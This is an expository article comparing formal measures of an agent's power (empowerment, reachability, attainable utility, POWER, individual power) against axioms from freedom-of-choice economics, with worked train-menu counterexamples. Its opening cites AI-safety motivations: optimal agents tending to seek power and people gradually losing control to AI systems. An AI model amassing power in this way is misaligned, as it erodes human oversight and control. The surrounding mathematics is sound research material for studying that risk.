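# Requirements and counterexamples for a formal measure of power

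## What a formal measure of power computes

A formal measure of power is a formula that takes a mathematical model of a situation and returns a number for how much an agent in that situation could bring about. The agent may be a person, a robot, a program or a member of a committee. People often make rough comparisons of this kind. For example, a free person has more power than a prisoner, and a chess player with forty legal moves usually has more than one with two. A formula makes such comparisons exact enough to compute or to use in a theorem.

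Many of the current candidate measures come from research on artificial intelligence. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives two reasons for wanting such a measure. The first is that agents that pursue their goals optimally tend to acquire power across a wide range of goals, so noticing that an AI system is amassing power requires a way to measure it. The second is that people may lose control to such systems through many small transfers, so someone has to track how much power people still have. Plausible formulas are easy to write down, but it is hard to justify choosing one over the others, and economists writing on freedom of choice and political scientists writing on voting power ran into much the same difficulty decades earlier.

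### States, actions and goals

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards). A state describes everything the model represents about the world at one moment. In each state the agent picks an action, and the transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. If the past matters, the modeller must include it in the state.

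A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each state. It may name one action or spread probability over several.

A goal can be a reward function or a set of states. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and whenever the agent is in that state, it receives the number. If the goal is a set of states, the agent attains it once the world enters the set. For example, "be in Paris" is the set of all states in which the traveller is in Paris. Some goals concern the path through the states, such as eating an apple after finishing the coffee, an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues. These goals can also be written as sets of states if each state records the history that led to it.

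Most models also discount the future. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its original value. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so γ roughly determines how far ahead rewards matter much to the total.

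A good deal of the argument about power needs only a single step. A menu is a one-step choice, written as a table of the probability that each action leads to each outcome. Picture a traveller on a platform who can board one of two trains, each of which ends up in the wrong town one time in ten:

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Train 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Train 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The towns are absorbing outcomes, meaning that the traveller stays there for good.

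### Empowerment

The oldest of the three main formulas comes from *Empowerment* (2005), in which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for one utility function that could serve any organism. A bacterium does well with sugar, a chimpanzee with high status, and a person with money, and each of these gives the organism more options for what to do next. Othello players had found a similar idea in "mobility", the number of moves open to a player.

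Counting actions is too crude, though. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv point out in a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, that an agent with a hundred actions has no control if it perceives the same result from all of them. The measure has to count different results instead, and make some allowance for chance.

Information theory has a quantity that does both. Treat the agent's action A as a signal sent down a noisy line, and the resulting state S′ as what arrives at the other end. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin toss has 1 bit. Suppose the agent picks its action at random, with probabilities p(a). The mutual information between action and result is the uncertainty about the result, H(S′), minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, H(S′ | A). The channel capacity is the largest value this difference can take over all choices of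 p(a), and empowerment is that capacity:

Empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of [ H(S′) − H(S′ | A) ]

For n-step empowerment, A becomes a sequence of n actions and S′ the state after the last one. The 2005 definition uses the agent's own sensor reading in place of S′, so an effect that the agent cannot perceive adds nothing to its empowerment. If the agent observes the whole state, the two versions give the same value.

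Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that when every action has one certain result, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. If an agent on an open grid can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions at each step, it can reach 5 cells in one step and 13 in two, which gives 2.32 and 3.70 bits. With noise there is generally no such shortcut, and the usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts from a probability distribution over the actions and repeatedly shifts probability towards those whose results differ most from the average.

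The score is calculated using a random choice of action, but this doesn't assume that the agent actually acts randomly. The formula doesn't include goals.

### Reachability and attainable utility

The two other measures grew out of a practical problem with robots. A robot told to carry a box across a room should not smash the vase in its path, but no designer can list everything that it ought to leave intact. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed watching which states the robot can still get to. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

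R(x; y) = max over policies of the expected value of γ to the power N

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. A state that is three certain steps away scores 0.729 at γ = 0.9, and a state the agent can never get to scores 0. Without discounting, at γ = 1, R(x; y) is simply the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach y.

The reachability score of x is the sum of R(x; y) over all states y, a kind of soft count of the states the agent can reach. Krakovna and colleagues do not propose this sum as a measure of power, but it is the most direct one to build from their function, and its simplicity makes it a useful comparison.

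Reaching a particular state is only one kind of goal. Attainable utility covers other goals too. It is the best expected value an agent could get from a state s for the goal given by a reward function R, written V(s, R). Alexander Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, developed the idea with colleagues, building on relative reachability.

Both quantities went to work inside penalties, and here a confusion is easy to fall into. The designer picks a baseline state, typically the one that would have resulted had the robot done nothing, and subtracts from the robot's reward an amount that grows with the difference between the actual state and the baseline:

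Relative reachability penalty = average over states y of max( R(baseline; y) − R(actual; y), 0 )

Attainable utility penalty = average over reward functions R of | V(baseline, R) − V(actual, R) |

On the podcast AXRP, Turner described the second as a penalty for how much the agent changes its ability to achieve a range of other goals. The hope was that an agent that stays able to pursue many random goals will also stay able to pursue the right one, even though nobody has managed to specify the right goal.

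A penalty on change does not measure power. Suppose a traveller is at a station with guaranteed trains to towns C and D, while the baseline is a station with guaranteed trains to A and B. Without discounting, and counting only towns, the reachability score is 2 at either station. The relative reachability penalty, averaged over the four towns, is still 1/2, because the formula counts the loss of A and B but not the gain of C and D. If the actual station instead serves A, B and C, the traveller has gained an option and lost none. The relative reachability penalty is then zero, but the attainable utility penalty, with one goal for each town, is positive because it counts gains as well as losses. Turning these penalties into a measure of power requires dropping the baseline and adding up what the agent can do from a single state.

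### POWER

Turner told AXRP that when he wrote his first paper, he had no formal account of why protecting random goals should protect the ones people care about, and that he wrote the second to find out. That second paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), starts from a view common among philosophers, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The natural formula is then the average attainable utility over a probability distribution of reward functions.

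They found two faults in the plain average. It includes the reward of the state in which the agent already stands, over which the agent has no control, and it tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Their measure, which they write in capitals, repairs both:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over reward functions R of [ V(s, R) − R(s) ]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward of the present state. The remaining rewards begin one step later and would sum to γ/(1 − γ) if each were 1, so the factor in front brings the result back to the scale of a single reward. POWER cannot exceed the average, over the same distribution, of the highest reward anywhere in the model. The paper's purpose was to prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to seek states with high POWER. The answer in any one case depends on the distribution of reward functions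 the modeller chooses.

### Three menus, three scores

On a menu with absorbing outcomes POWER takes a simpler form. Boarding a train fixes the traveller's reward for every later step, so V(s, R) − R(s) equals γ/(1 − γ) times the expected reward of the best train. The factor in front cancels the γ/(1 − γ), and discounting drops out altogether:

POWER of a menu = the average, over rewards r, of max over actions a of the sum over outcomes o of p(o | a) × r(o)

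For the examples, give each town an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1.

With two sure trains to two towns, empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The traveller goes to whichever town has the higher reward, so POWER is the average of the larger of two uniform draws. The chance that all n draws fall below x is xⁿ, so the average of the largest is n/(n + 1), here 2/3. The undiscounted reachability score is 1 + 1 = 2. It counts only outcomes, since the platform would add the same 1 to every menu. A third sure train to a third town raises empowerment to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, POWER to 3/4 and the reachability score to 3.

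Each unreliable train in the table above reaches its intended town nine times in ten, so whichever one the traveller boards, 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the destination remain. Only H(S′) can vary, and it peaks at 1 bit when the traveller picks each train half the time, so empowerment is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. For POWER, the traveller boards the train aimed at the better town. The better of two uniform rewards averages 2/3 and the worse 1/3, so POWER is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.633. The reachability score is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, although no single train gives the traveller a 0.9 chance of reaching each town.

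| Menu | Empowerment | POWER | Reachability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sure outcomes | 1 bit | 0.667 | 2 |
| Three sure outcomes | 1.585 bits | 0.750 | 3 |
| Two outcomes, each hit with probability 0.9 | 0.531 bits | 0.633 | 1.8 |

All three measures rank the menus in the same order, but with different gaps between them. Unreliable trains reduce the traveller's empowerment by 47 percent, POWER by 5 percent and reachability score by 10 percent.

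Part of that disagreement arises only because the scales start at different points. A traveller with a single train and a single destination has no choice, and scores 0 bits of empowerment but 1/2 on POWER and 1 on reachability. Measured from those starting points, POWER and reachability both fall by exactly a fifth, while empowerment still falls by nearly half. The remaining disagreement is about how heavily a measure should count unreliability.

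### A fourth formula: individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, want an AI system that looks after the power of the people around it. They object that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals, so they start with a goal family, a list of sets of states that a person might want to bring about. Every state must belong to at least one of these sets, so that the person's present state always attains at least one goal.

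For each goal g they define a capability C(s, g), the discounted probability that the person would attain g if he or she pursued it. It is 1 if s already lies in g and 0 if s is a final state outside g. In every other state it is γ times the expected capability at the next step. The expectation follows a model of how the person would really behave in pursuit of g, errors included, whereas POWER and reachability both assume the best possible policy. Individual power adds up the capabilities:

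Individual power(s) = log₂ of the sum over goals g of C(s, g) to the power ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. They derive the form of this formula from axioms.

### What to ask of a formula

The choice of formula matters partly because different formulas can rank different states as best. In random one-step environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment, individual power and a third quantity, how much information a person's path gives about their goal. The scores were correlated, but they agreed on the best state only about half the time.

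Some comparisons of power can be settled without any formula, and identifying them helps show where there is room for disagreement. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) starts from inclusion, ranking one situation at least as high as another if every lottery over outcomes available in the second is also available in the first. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) applies the same idea to whole futures and notes that ranking at least as high amounts to doing at least as well for every possible utility function.

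Inclusion gives only a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked. Oberman's example compares a wealthy but housebound person with a poor but mobile one, each of whom can do things the other cannot. A measure that returns a single number has to rank them somehow. Measures that respect inclusion never contradict one another on the pairs it ranks, but they can disagree on all the others. Requirements are meant to limit this disagreement.

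Authors differ on what to require of a measure of power. Heitzig and Potham use seven axioms to get from capabilities to individual power. Oberman, who studies an AI system that can only give advice, sets four conditions. First, the measure must not rely on a distribution over reward functions. Second, it must track the ability to change outcomes, not the luck of having good ones within reach. Third, it must be zero for an adviser whose messages have no effect. Fourth, subtracting one value from another must give the amount of power lost. Oberman rejects POWER because it fails the first two conditions and empowerment because it fails the fourth.

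The requirements that matter most for comparing the formulas are these:

- Adding an option never lowers power (weak option monotonicity), or always raises it (strict option monotonicity).
- Power rises when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one (reliability preference).
- The score does not depend on which goal the agent happens to have.
- The ranking of two situations does not hang on the modeller's guess about which goals are likely.
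- Merging several states of the model into one (coarse-graining), or splitting one into several (refinement), does not change the ranking.
- The ranking does not reverse when the modeller picks a different time horizon or discount factor.
- An option adds to power only so far as the agent could find it and carry it out.
- Power is the same whether or not the agent uses it.
- In a weighted vote, a voter with more votes never has less power than a voter with fewer.

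Some of these began as objections to particular designs. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier treatment of individual power, does not equate goals with single states, partly because such a goal family would behave badly if someone refined the model.

A measure would deserve the name "canonical" if exactly one formula satisfied requirements like these, apart from the choice of unit, such as metres or feet for length. Individual power comes close under its own axioms, but they leave open the exponent ζ as well as a constant multiplier, which only sets the unit.

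## Adding options to a choice set

The simplest way to give someone more power is to give them another option. Suppose a railway adds a train that a traveller can take and leaves the other trains unchanged. Whatever the new train is, weak option monotonicity requires that the traveller's power not fall, and strict option monotonicity requires that it rise. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call the weak form uncontroversial and expect any sensible ranking of freedom to satisfy it. The strict form is harder to defend, because the new train might run to the same town at the same time as an old one.

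A further requirement, dominance, compares menus by what their options offer. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, describe each option by its level on several dimensions of welfare, such as mobility or nourishment. One menu weakly dominates another if, for every option on the other menu, it has one that is at least as good on every dimension. It strictly dominates if it also has an option that nothing on the other menu matches. (In a version they call strong dominance, the unmatched advantage also has to be large enough to notice.)

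Suppose the traveller rates trains for speed and comfort. A menu with trains rated (4, 2) and (2, 4) strictly dominates a menu whose only train is rated (2, 3). If the railway adds the (2, 3) train to the better menu, the old and new versions weakly dominate each other, so a measure that respects dominance must give them the same score.

Dominance therefore implies weak monotonicity, because a menu with added options still contains every original option, and each option matches itself. It also contradicts strict monotonicity wherever someone can add a duplicate or an inferior option. For empowerment, POWER and the reachability score, the menu contains only the probability of each outcome, not ratings. The closest equivalent to a matched option is one whose probabilities the agent could already produce another way.

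### Why the three scores never fall

If nobody else reacts to a new action, it does not change what the old actions do. If the agent also chooses optimally, each formula takes a maximum over the agent's options, so adding one cannot lower that maximum.

Empowerment is a maximum over probability distributions on the actions. Every old distribution remains available, with probability zero on the new action, so the maximum cannot fall. For POWER, every old policy remains available and has the same value as before under each reward function. The best value for each reward function therefore cannot fall, and neither can the average over reward functions. The same argument applies to the reachability score, one target state at a time.

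Both assumptions matter, because extra options can hurt people who choose imperfectly, as Heitzig and Potham find for very long menus, or people whose rivals respond to the change. POWER also requires the modeller to leave the old towns' rewards unchanged if the new train goes to a new town. Independent rewards for each town ensure this. But if the modeller splits a fixed total reward of 1 between the towns at a uniformly random point, POWER falls from 1 to 3/4 when a second town joins the first, because the first town no longer gets the whole reward.

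### Options that add nothing

If one train is certain to reach town A and another is certain to reach town B, adding a second such train to A leaves empowerment at 1 bit, POWER at 2/3 and the reachability score at 2. Whether an option counts as a duplicate depends on what the modeller treats as a result. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compute empowerment over the whole path through the states, so their measure would rise if the second train took a different route to A and the model recorded the route.

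A mixture of existing options is a less obvious case. Suppose the railway adds a train that goes to A or B on the toss of a coin. It copies neither of the old trains, but the traveller could already have tossed a coin to choose between them. The new train's expected reward is the average of the two towns' rewards, which never exceeds the better one, so POWER stays the same. Its chance of reaching each town is only a half, so the reachability score stays the same too.

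For empowerment, suppose a traveller chooses trains at random and sometimes takes the mystery train. If they instead toss a coin between the two sure trains whenever they would have taken the mystery train, they end up in each town as often as before. H(S′) therefore does not change, but H(S′ | A) is lower because the action now determines the destination. *Capacity-Maximizing Input Symbol Selection for Discrete Memoryless Channels* (Egger, Bitar and colleagues, 2024) states the general result that removing an action does not reduce capacity if its outcome probabilities are a mixture of those of other actions.

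These failures of the strict form are easy to accept. An agent that can choose at random already has every mixture of its actions, and a measure that increased when an action was duplicated would only be counting labels, not distinct actions. A fairer test adds an option that is neither a copy nor a mixture of existing ones.

POWER passes this test if the distribution over reward functions gives every region positive probability. If a new action is not a mixture of the old ones, it does strictly better than all of them under some reward function. It remains best under small enough changes to that reward function, so it is best for a positive share of reward functions and raises the average.

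Empowerment does not pass. Take three towns and three possible actions:

| | Town A | Town B | Town C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action a | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Action b | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Action c | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.3 |

At first the traveller has only options a and b. Each leads to town C with probability 0.05, as does every mixture of the two, so c offers something new. One can find how adding c changes empowerment without running an algorithm by using a condition that holds at the optimum.

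Let q be the overall probabilities of the three towns when the traveller picks actions at random in some proportion. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures, in bits, how far the results of one action lie from q:

D(a‖q) = sum over outcomes o of p(o | a) × log₂( p(o | a) / q(o) )

The mutual information between action and outcome is the average of these divergences, weighted by how often the traveller picks each action. At the optimum, every action the traveller uses has a divergence equal to the capacity, and no unused action has a higher one. If one did, the traveller could raise the mutual information by moving some probability to it. Egger and colleagues also use an upper bound on the capacity. If any other distribution replaces q, the capacity is at most the largest divergence of any action from that distribution.

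With a and b alone, the best choice is to pick each half the time, which gives q = (0.475, 0.475, 0.05). Both actions have a divergence of 0.667 bits from this q, so the capacity is 0.667 bits. The divergence of c from the same q is

2 × 0.35 × log₂(0.35/0.475) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.05) = −0.308 + 0.775 = 0.467 bits

With c on the menu, the largest divergence from q is still 0.667, so the capacity cannot exceed 0.667 bits. By weak monotonicity it cannot fall below that either, so it stays exactly where it was. The other two scores rise:

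| Menu | Empowerment | POWER | Reachability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.667 bits | 0.642 | 1.85 |
| a, b and c | 0.667 bits | 0.651 | 2.10 |

Action c is the best choice for about 15 percent of reward functions, those in which town C is worth much more than A and B. If C is worth 1 and the others 0.2 each, the traveller's expected reward is 0.24 from a or b and 0.44 from c. Individual power also rises if being in town C is one of the goals, because Heitzig and Potham's axioms make it strictly increasing in every capability.

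The example does not depend on these exact numbers. If c splits its remaining probability evenly between A and B, its chance of reaching C has to exceed about 0.36 before empowerment changes. A traveller's chance of reaching C could therefore rise from 5 percent to 35 percent with no change in empowerment. Channel capacity measures how well someone watching the destinations could work out which action the traveller took. Seven times in ten, c leads to A or B, where it looks just like a or b, so using it would lose more information about the action than it would add.

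Egger and colleagues cite the related fact that full capacity can always be reached with no more actions than there are outcomes. If a traveller can choose among 100 different lotteries over three towns, some three of them give as much empowerment as all 100. This property is reasonable for a communication line but odd for a measure of how many options a person has.

The reachability score misses a different kind of option, the safe compromise. Suppose one train goes to A or C with even odds, another goes to B or C with even odds, and the railway adds a third that goes to A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. No single town becomes easier to reach, so the score stays at 1.5. Empowerment also stays at 0.5 bits. But a traveller who likes A and B and dislikes C now has an 80 percent chance of reaching a town they like, up from 50 percent, and POWER rises from 0.583 to 0.602. Individual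 power would register the new train only if the goal family included being in either A or B.

### Pattanaik and Xu's theorem

Economists came to the same requirement from the study of freedom of choice, where the options on a menu are usually sure things. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for ranking such menus by the freedom they offer:

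- Indifference between no-choice situations: any two menus with a single option each offer the same freedom.
- Strict monotonicity: a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two menus, neither of which has it, does not change how they rank.

Each axiom sounds harmless, but the only transitive ranking that satisfies all three is the one that ranks sets by their number of options. A ranking is transitive if, whenever X ranks at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, X also ranks at least as high as Z.

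The proof starts with indifference, by which the menus {x} and {y} tie. Adding z to both preserves the tie, by independence, so {x, z} ties with {y, z}. Swapping one option for another therefore never changes a menu's rank, and since a chain of swaps turns any menu into any other of the same size, all menus of the same size tie. By strict monotonicity, {x, y} ranks above {x}. Adding z to both preserves this order, so {x, y, z} ranks above {x, z}. Repeating this step shows that every menu ranks above any menu made by removing one of its options. By transitivity, a menu with more options then ranks above any menu with fewer. The proof doesn't need to assume that any two menus are comparable, since this follows from the axioms.

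On sure trains to different towns, all three AI measures rise with the number of towns, so they agree with the counting rule there.

Some people defended counting options. In their survey *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) describe a similar measure by Steiner, who used the fraction of a fixed list of actions that a person is free to perform. But they report that many people, including Pattanaik and Xu, found counting too naive. Counting also gives no answer for infinite menus, such as all the baskets of goods that a consumer can afford, although Pattanaik and Xu later proposed a replacement based on volume.

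Van Hees (2004) writes in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that Pattanaik and Xu saw their theorem as a sort of impossibility result. An ordinary impossibility theorem proves that no ranking satisfies a set of axioms. Here one ranking satisfies them, but hardly anyone wants it, so at least one of the axioms must be rejected.

There is some disagreement about which axiom is crucial. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, relaxed the axioms in turn. Replacing strict monotonicity with weak monotonicity allows only one more ranking, the trivial one in which all menus tie. Foster then dropped the half of independence that covers removing a common option and kept the half that covers adding one. This also allows rankings that count options up to some cap, beyond which further options make no difference. Since counting remains after both changes, Foster concludes that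 the crucial axiom is indifference between no-choice situations. Amartya Sen criticized the same axiom, arguing that some options are worthless to the person choosing.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves suspected independence, and the AI measures show that giving it up entirely is enough. With independent uniform rewards, all of them satisfy indifference between no-choice situations, since a menu with a single action gets the same score wherever the action leads. They also give a higher score to any two actions with different outcome probabilities. But they break independence. A sure train to A and a sure train to B tie, so add to both menus a train x that reaches A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1:

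| Menu | Empowerment | POWER | Reachability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure train to A, and x | 0.055 bits | 0.517 | 1.1 |
| Sure train to B, and x | 0.763 bits | 0.650 | 1.9 |

Train x is almost a copy of the sure train to A, and it does little for a traveller who already has that one.

### Similar options and diversity

Pattanaik and Xu's own example against independence has the same form. By indifference, a menu with only a train ties with a menu with only a blue car. By independence, the menus still tie when a red car is added to both, although the choice between two cars is obviously narrower than the choice between a train and a car. Fayard and colleagues similarly argue that ten ways of walking to work arguably offer less freedom than one way of walking and one of cycling.

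The AI measures get such cases right when similar options lead to overlapping outcomes, as with train x. They can get them wrong if the modeller treats "arrived by red car" and "arrived by blue car" as separate states, because the two cars are then as different from each other as either is from the train.

A natural first repair is to give each option a fixed weight and add up the weights, but this does not account for similarity, because a red car gets the same weight whether the alternative is a blue car or a train. Barberà and colleagues describe a theorem by Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy that derives such a weighted count from axioms about sharing scarce options among several people.

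In *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) proposed comparing the range of the options instead. Options are treated as points in a space, and a menu offers more freedom if it has a larger convex hull, the smallest region that contains all of its points and everything between them. Van Hees objects that this makes everything in the middle irrelevant. Suppose that the options are political opinions on a scale from left to right. A country that permits only the two extreme opinions would offer as much freedom of speech as one that permits the whole scale, and more than one that bans only the extreme right. Klemisch-Ahlert accepted that moderate opinions add nothing once the extremes are legal. Rosenbaum's proposal to use the largest distance between any two options has the same consequence, which Rosenbaum recognized as a problem.

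Convex hulls also explain why mixtures add nothing to empowerment or POWER. The reasoning is sound there because an agent with two actions can already produce any mixture of them by choosing at random. It doesn't extend to opinions, since choosing at random between two extreme opinions doesn't express a moderate one.

Pattanaik and Xu later tried sorting options into groups of similar ones and counting the groups. This solves the problem of the two cars, but it allows no degrees of similarity. In an example from van Hees, a blue train and a red bus count as just as diverse as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

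Van Hees then looked for a ranking that does use degrees, assuming a known distance between any two options and weakening the independence condition to take these distances into account. When two menus tie and the same option is added to both, the menu further from the new option now ranks higher. If one menu already ranks higher, it continues to do so as long as the new option is at least as far from it as from the other. These conditions also require a distance from an option to a whole menu, and the obvious definition is the distance to the nearest option on that menu.

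This leads to a contradiction with only four options, such as holidays in Greece of 1, 2, 3 or 4 weeks. The argument starts from the menus {1} and {4}, which tie by indifference between no-choice situations because each contains only one option.

- Add 3 to both. It is two weeks from 1 but only one from 4, so {1, 3} beats {3, 4}. Now add 2 to both. It is one week from the nearest option on each menu, so {1, 2, 3} beats {2, 3, 4}.
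- Go back to {1} and {4} and add 2 first. It is further from 4, so {2, 4} beats {1, 2}. Now add 3 to both. It is one week from the nearest option on each menu, so {2, 3, 4} beats {1, 2, 3}.

The verdict depends on the order in which someone adds the options, which makes no sense for a ranking of the final menus. Using the distance to the furthest option on the menu fails in much the same way.

Ranking new options by their total distance from those already on the menu is consistent but unattractive. Suppose a menu has options at 0 and 10 on some scale. A near copy of the first option, at −0.1, has a total distance of 10.2, while an option at 5, halfway between the two, has a total distance of 10. Van Hees tried to prevent this by requiring that a near copy never add more freedom than a clearly different option. That requirement contradicts the rule that the more distant addition is worth more,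 whether distance is total or average.

These results rule out several ways of revising the independence axiom, but they do not show that diversity is unmeasurable. Van Hees points to a measure by Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu that also uses the distance to the nearest option and satisfies both indifference between no-choice situations and strict monotonicity. It avoids the contradiction because its independence axiom is weaker. The philosopher Ian Carter, among others, denies that the variety of a person's options affects how free they are.

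### Essential options

Another way to avoid naive counting is to count only the options that matter. Clemens Puppe calls an option essential to a menu if removing it would reduce freedom. This definition leaves open which options are essential. A common answer is that an option is essential if at least one reasonable person would like it best on the menu.

Barberà and colleagues report a result by Jones and Sugden, who had already worked with a similar notion. Suppose adding an option increases freedom if some reasonable person would strictly prefer it to everything else on the menu, and otherwise makes no difference. This conflicts with indifference between no-choice situations whenever everyone ranks two options the same way, such as a fresh apple and a rotten one. Adding the fresh apple to the rotten one increases freedom, so {fresh, rotten} beats {rotten}. Adding the rotten apple to the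 fresh one changes nothing, so {fresh, rotten} ties with {fresh}. Therefore {fresh} beats {rotten}, but by indifference they tie. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson, 2019) later built a paradox from five conditions, one of which is that options like the rotten apple do not add to the value of having a choice.

POWER has the same conflict. With independent uniform rewards, single-option menus tie, but the rotten apple adds to the score because some reward functions give it the higher reward. If the modeller instead always gives the fresh apple a higher reward, the rotten apple adds nothing to a menu that has the fresh one, but the two single-option menus no longer tie.

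Puppe and Xu turned the idea into a complete rule, which compares two menus by pooling them, finding the essential options in the pool, and checking which menu contains more of those. But the rule can rank menus in a cycle. Their counterexample, recast here as a choice of transport, has three buses (one cheap, one quick and one scenic), two ferries to different islands, and a train that is better than every bus in every respect.

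- Three buses beat two ferries, by three essential options to two.
- Two ferries beat the train, by two to one.
- The train beats the three buses, by one to nothing, because no bus is essential once the train is in the pool.

Puppe and Xu prove that their rule is transitive only if a single ranking of the options, possibly with ties, determines which are essential. The rule then counts how many of the options tied for best are in each menu. If all options tie, this is Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule. If none do, only the best option matters. They conclude that a satisfactory ranking needs more information than a list of essential options, such as how similar the options are.

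Their analysis also relies on a consistency condition, under which an option that is essential to a long menu must be essential to any shorter menu that contains it. If an option contributes nothing to a short menu, it is hard to see how it could contribute to a longer one. POWER and the reachability score satisfy this condition. For any given reward function or target state, a new option contributes only if it beats the best existing one, and lengthening the menu never makes that easier.

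Empowerment violates this requirement. The two earlier trains, one with even odds of A or C and the other with even odds of B or C, give 0.5 bits. A third train with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for A, B and C adds nothing, because its divergence is 0.278 bits, which is below 0.5. But if there is also a fourth train, with even odds of A or B, the traveller has 0.585 bits of empowerment without the third train and 0.618 with it. The fourth train makes C a rarer destination overall, so an action that usually leads to C becomes easier to recognize. Egger and colleagues note that capacity does not, in general, show diminishing returns as the number of actions grows. Anyone who uses empowerment to prune a menu by dropping each option that adds nothing at the time may therefore drop one that would have mattered after the next addition.

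## Reliable and unreliable ways to reach an outcome

An agent can also gain power when an option it already has starts to work more often. For example, a traveller gains power if a train that used to reach the right town six times in ten now reaches it nine times in ten. The weak form of the reliability requirement is that making an action more likely to achieve its intended outcome never lowers power.

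Making an action more likely to reach one outcome makes it less likely to reach some other outcome, which the agent may have wanted. Suppose one train always goes to town A, while another goes to A half the time and to B otherwise. If the railway makes the second train reach A every time, the traveller can no longer get to B, so a measure of power should fall. Empowerment falls from 0.32 bits to 0, POWER (with independent uniform rewards, as before) from 0.583 to 0.5, and the reachability score from 1.5 to 1.

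An exact statement therefore has to ensure that the agent can still reach the outcome that loses probability. Suppose every action either hits its own target or ends in a shared failure outcome, and the agent can also do nothing, which always leads to the failure outcome. Weak reliability then requires that power not fall when an action's chance of hitting its target goes up. Empowerment, POWER and the reachability score all meet this requirement, because the agent can still reproduce the old action's probabilities. If the chance rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the agent can get 0.6 again by taking the new action with probability 2/3 and otherwise doing nothing. Individual power also meets the requirement if the person picks the best action for each goal, since no capability drops.

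Without the do-nothing action, individual power can fail. Take four actions, each of which hits its own target with probability p and otherwise ends in the shared failure. Empowerment is 2p bits, POWER is 0.5 + 0.3p and the reachability score is 1 + 3p, so all three rise steadily with p. If each of the five outcomes is a goal, individual power with ζ = 2 is

log₂( 4p² + (1 − p)² )

This is 0 bits at p = 0, falls to −0.32 bits at p = 0.2 and only gets back to 0 at p = 0.4. A person whose actions always fail would have more power than one whose actions work a fifth of the time, because a certain failure counts as one fully attained goal. The modeller can't simply drop failure from the goal family, since Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to some goal. (That includes the platform, which would add the same 1 inside the logarithm for every menu. The one-step examples here leave it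 out, along with discounting.)

### Reliability preference

The strong form is Heitzig and Potham's axiom of reliability preference. If a person is less capable of attaining goal g than goal g′, then shifting some capability from g to g′, while leaving every other goal unchanged, must increase the person's power.

Heitzig and Potham also call the axiom "Dual Pigou–Dalton", after a principle in welfare economics under which moving income from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement. Their axiom favours the opposite transfer, from the goal that is worse off to the one that is better off. They apply the original principle between people, however, so their AI system would favour equal power across a population but unequal capabilities across one person's goals.

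Their example is that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes should count as more powerful than one who can choose between two coin tosses. Say that one coin leads to town A or B and the other to C or D. The person with the coins has a capability of 1/2 for each of the four towns. Moving all of B's capability to A, and all of D's to C, gives two certain towns and two impossible ones. (The axiom strictly needs a gap between the two goals at the start, but Heitzig and Potham also require the measure to be continuous, which extends the result to equal capabilities.)

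The reachability score is 2 in both cases, because a transfer never changes the sum. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because the two coins lead to different pairs of towns, so an observer who sees the destination always knows which coin the person chose. Both measures therefore break the axiom. POWER is higher for the certain outcomes (0.667) than for the coins (0.617), because the average of two towns' rewards varies less than the reward of a single town, so picking the better of two averages gains less.

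### Two sure outcomes against four half-chances

The comparison is harder when one menu offers certainty and the other offers more targets. Menu A offers two sure outcomes. Menu B offers four actions, each of which reaches its own target with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in a failure outcome shared by all four. The last row of the table adds a do-nothing action to menu B.

| Menu | Empowerment | POWER | Reachability score | Individual power (ζ = 2) |
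|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two sure outcomes | 1 bit | 0.667 | 2 | 1 bit |
| B: four half-chances | 1 bit | 0.650 | 2.5 | 0.32 bits |
| B plus doing nothing | 1 bit | 0.667 | 3 | 1 bit |

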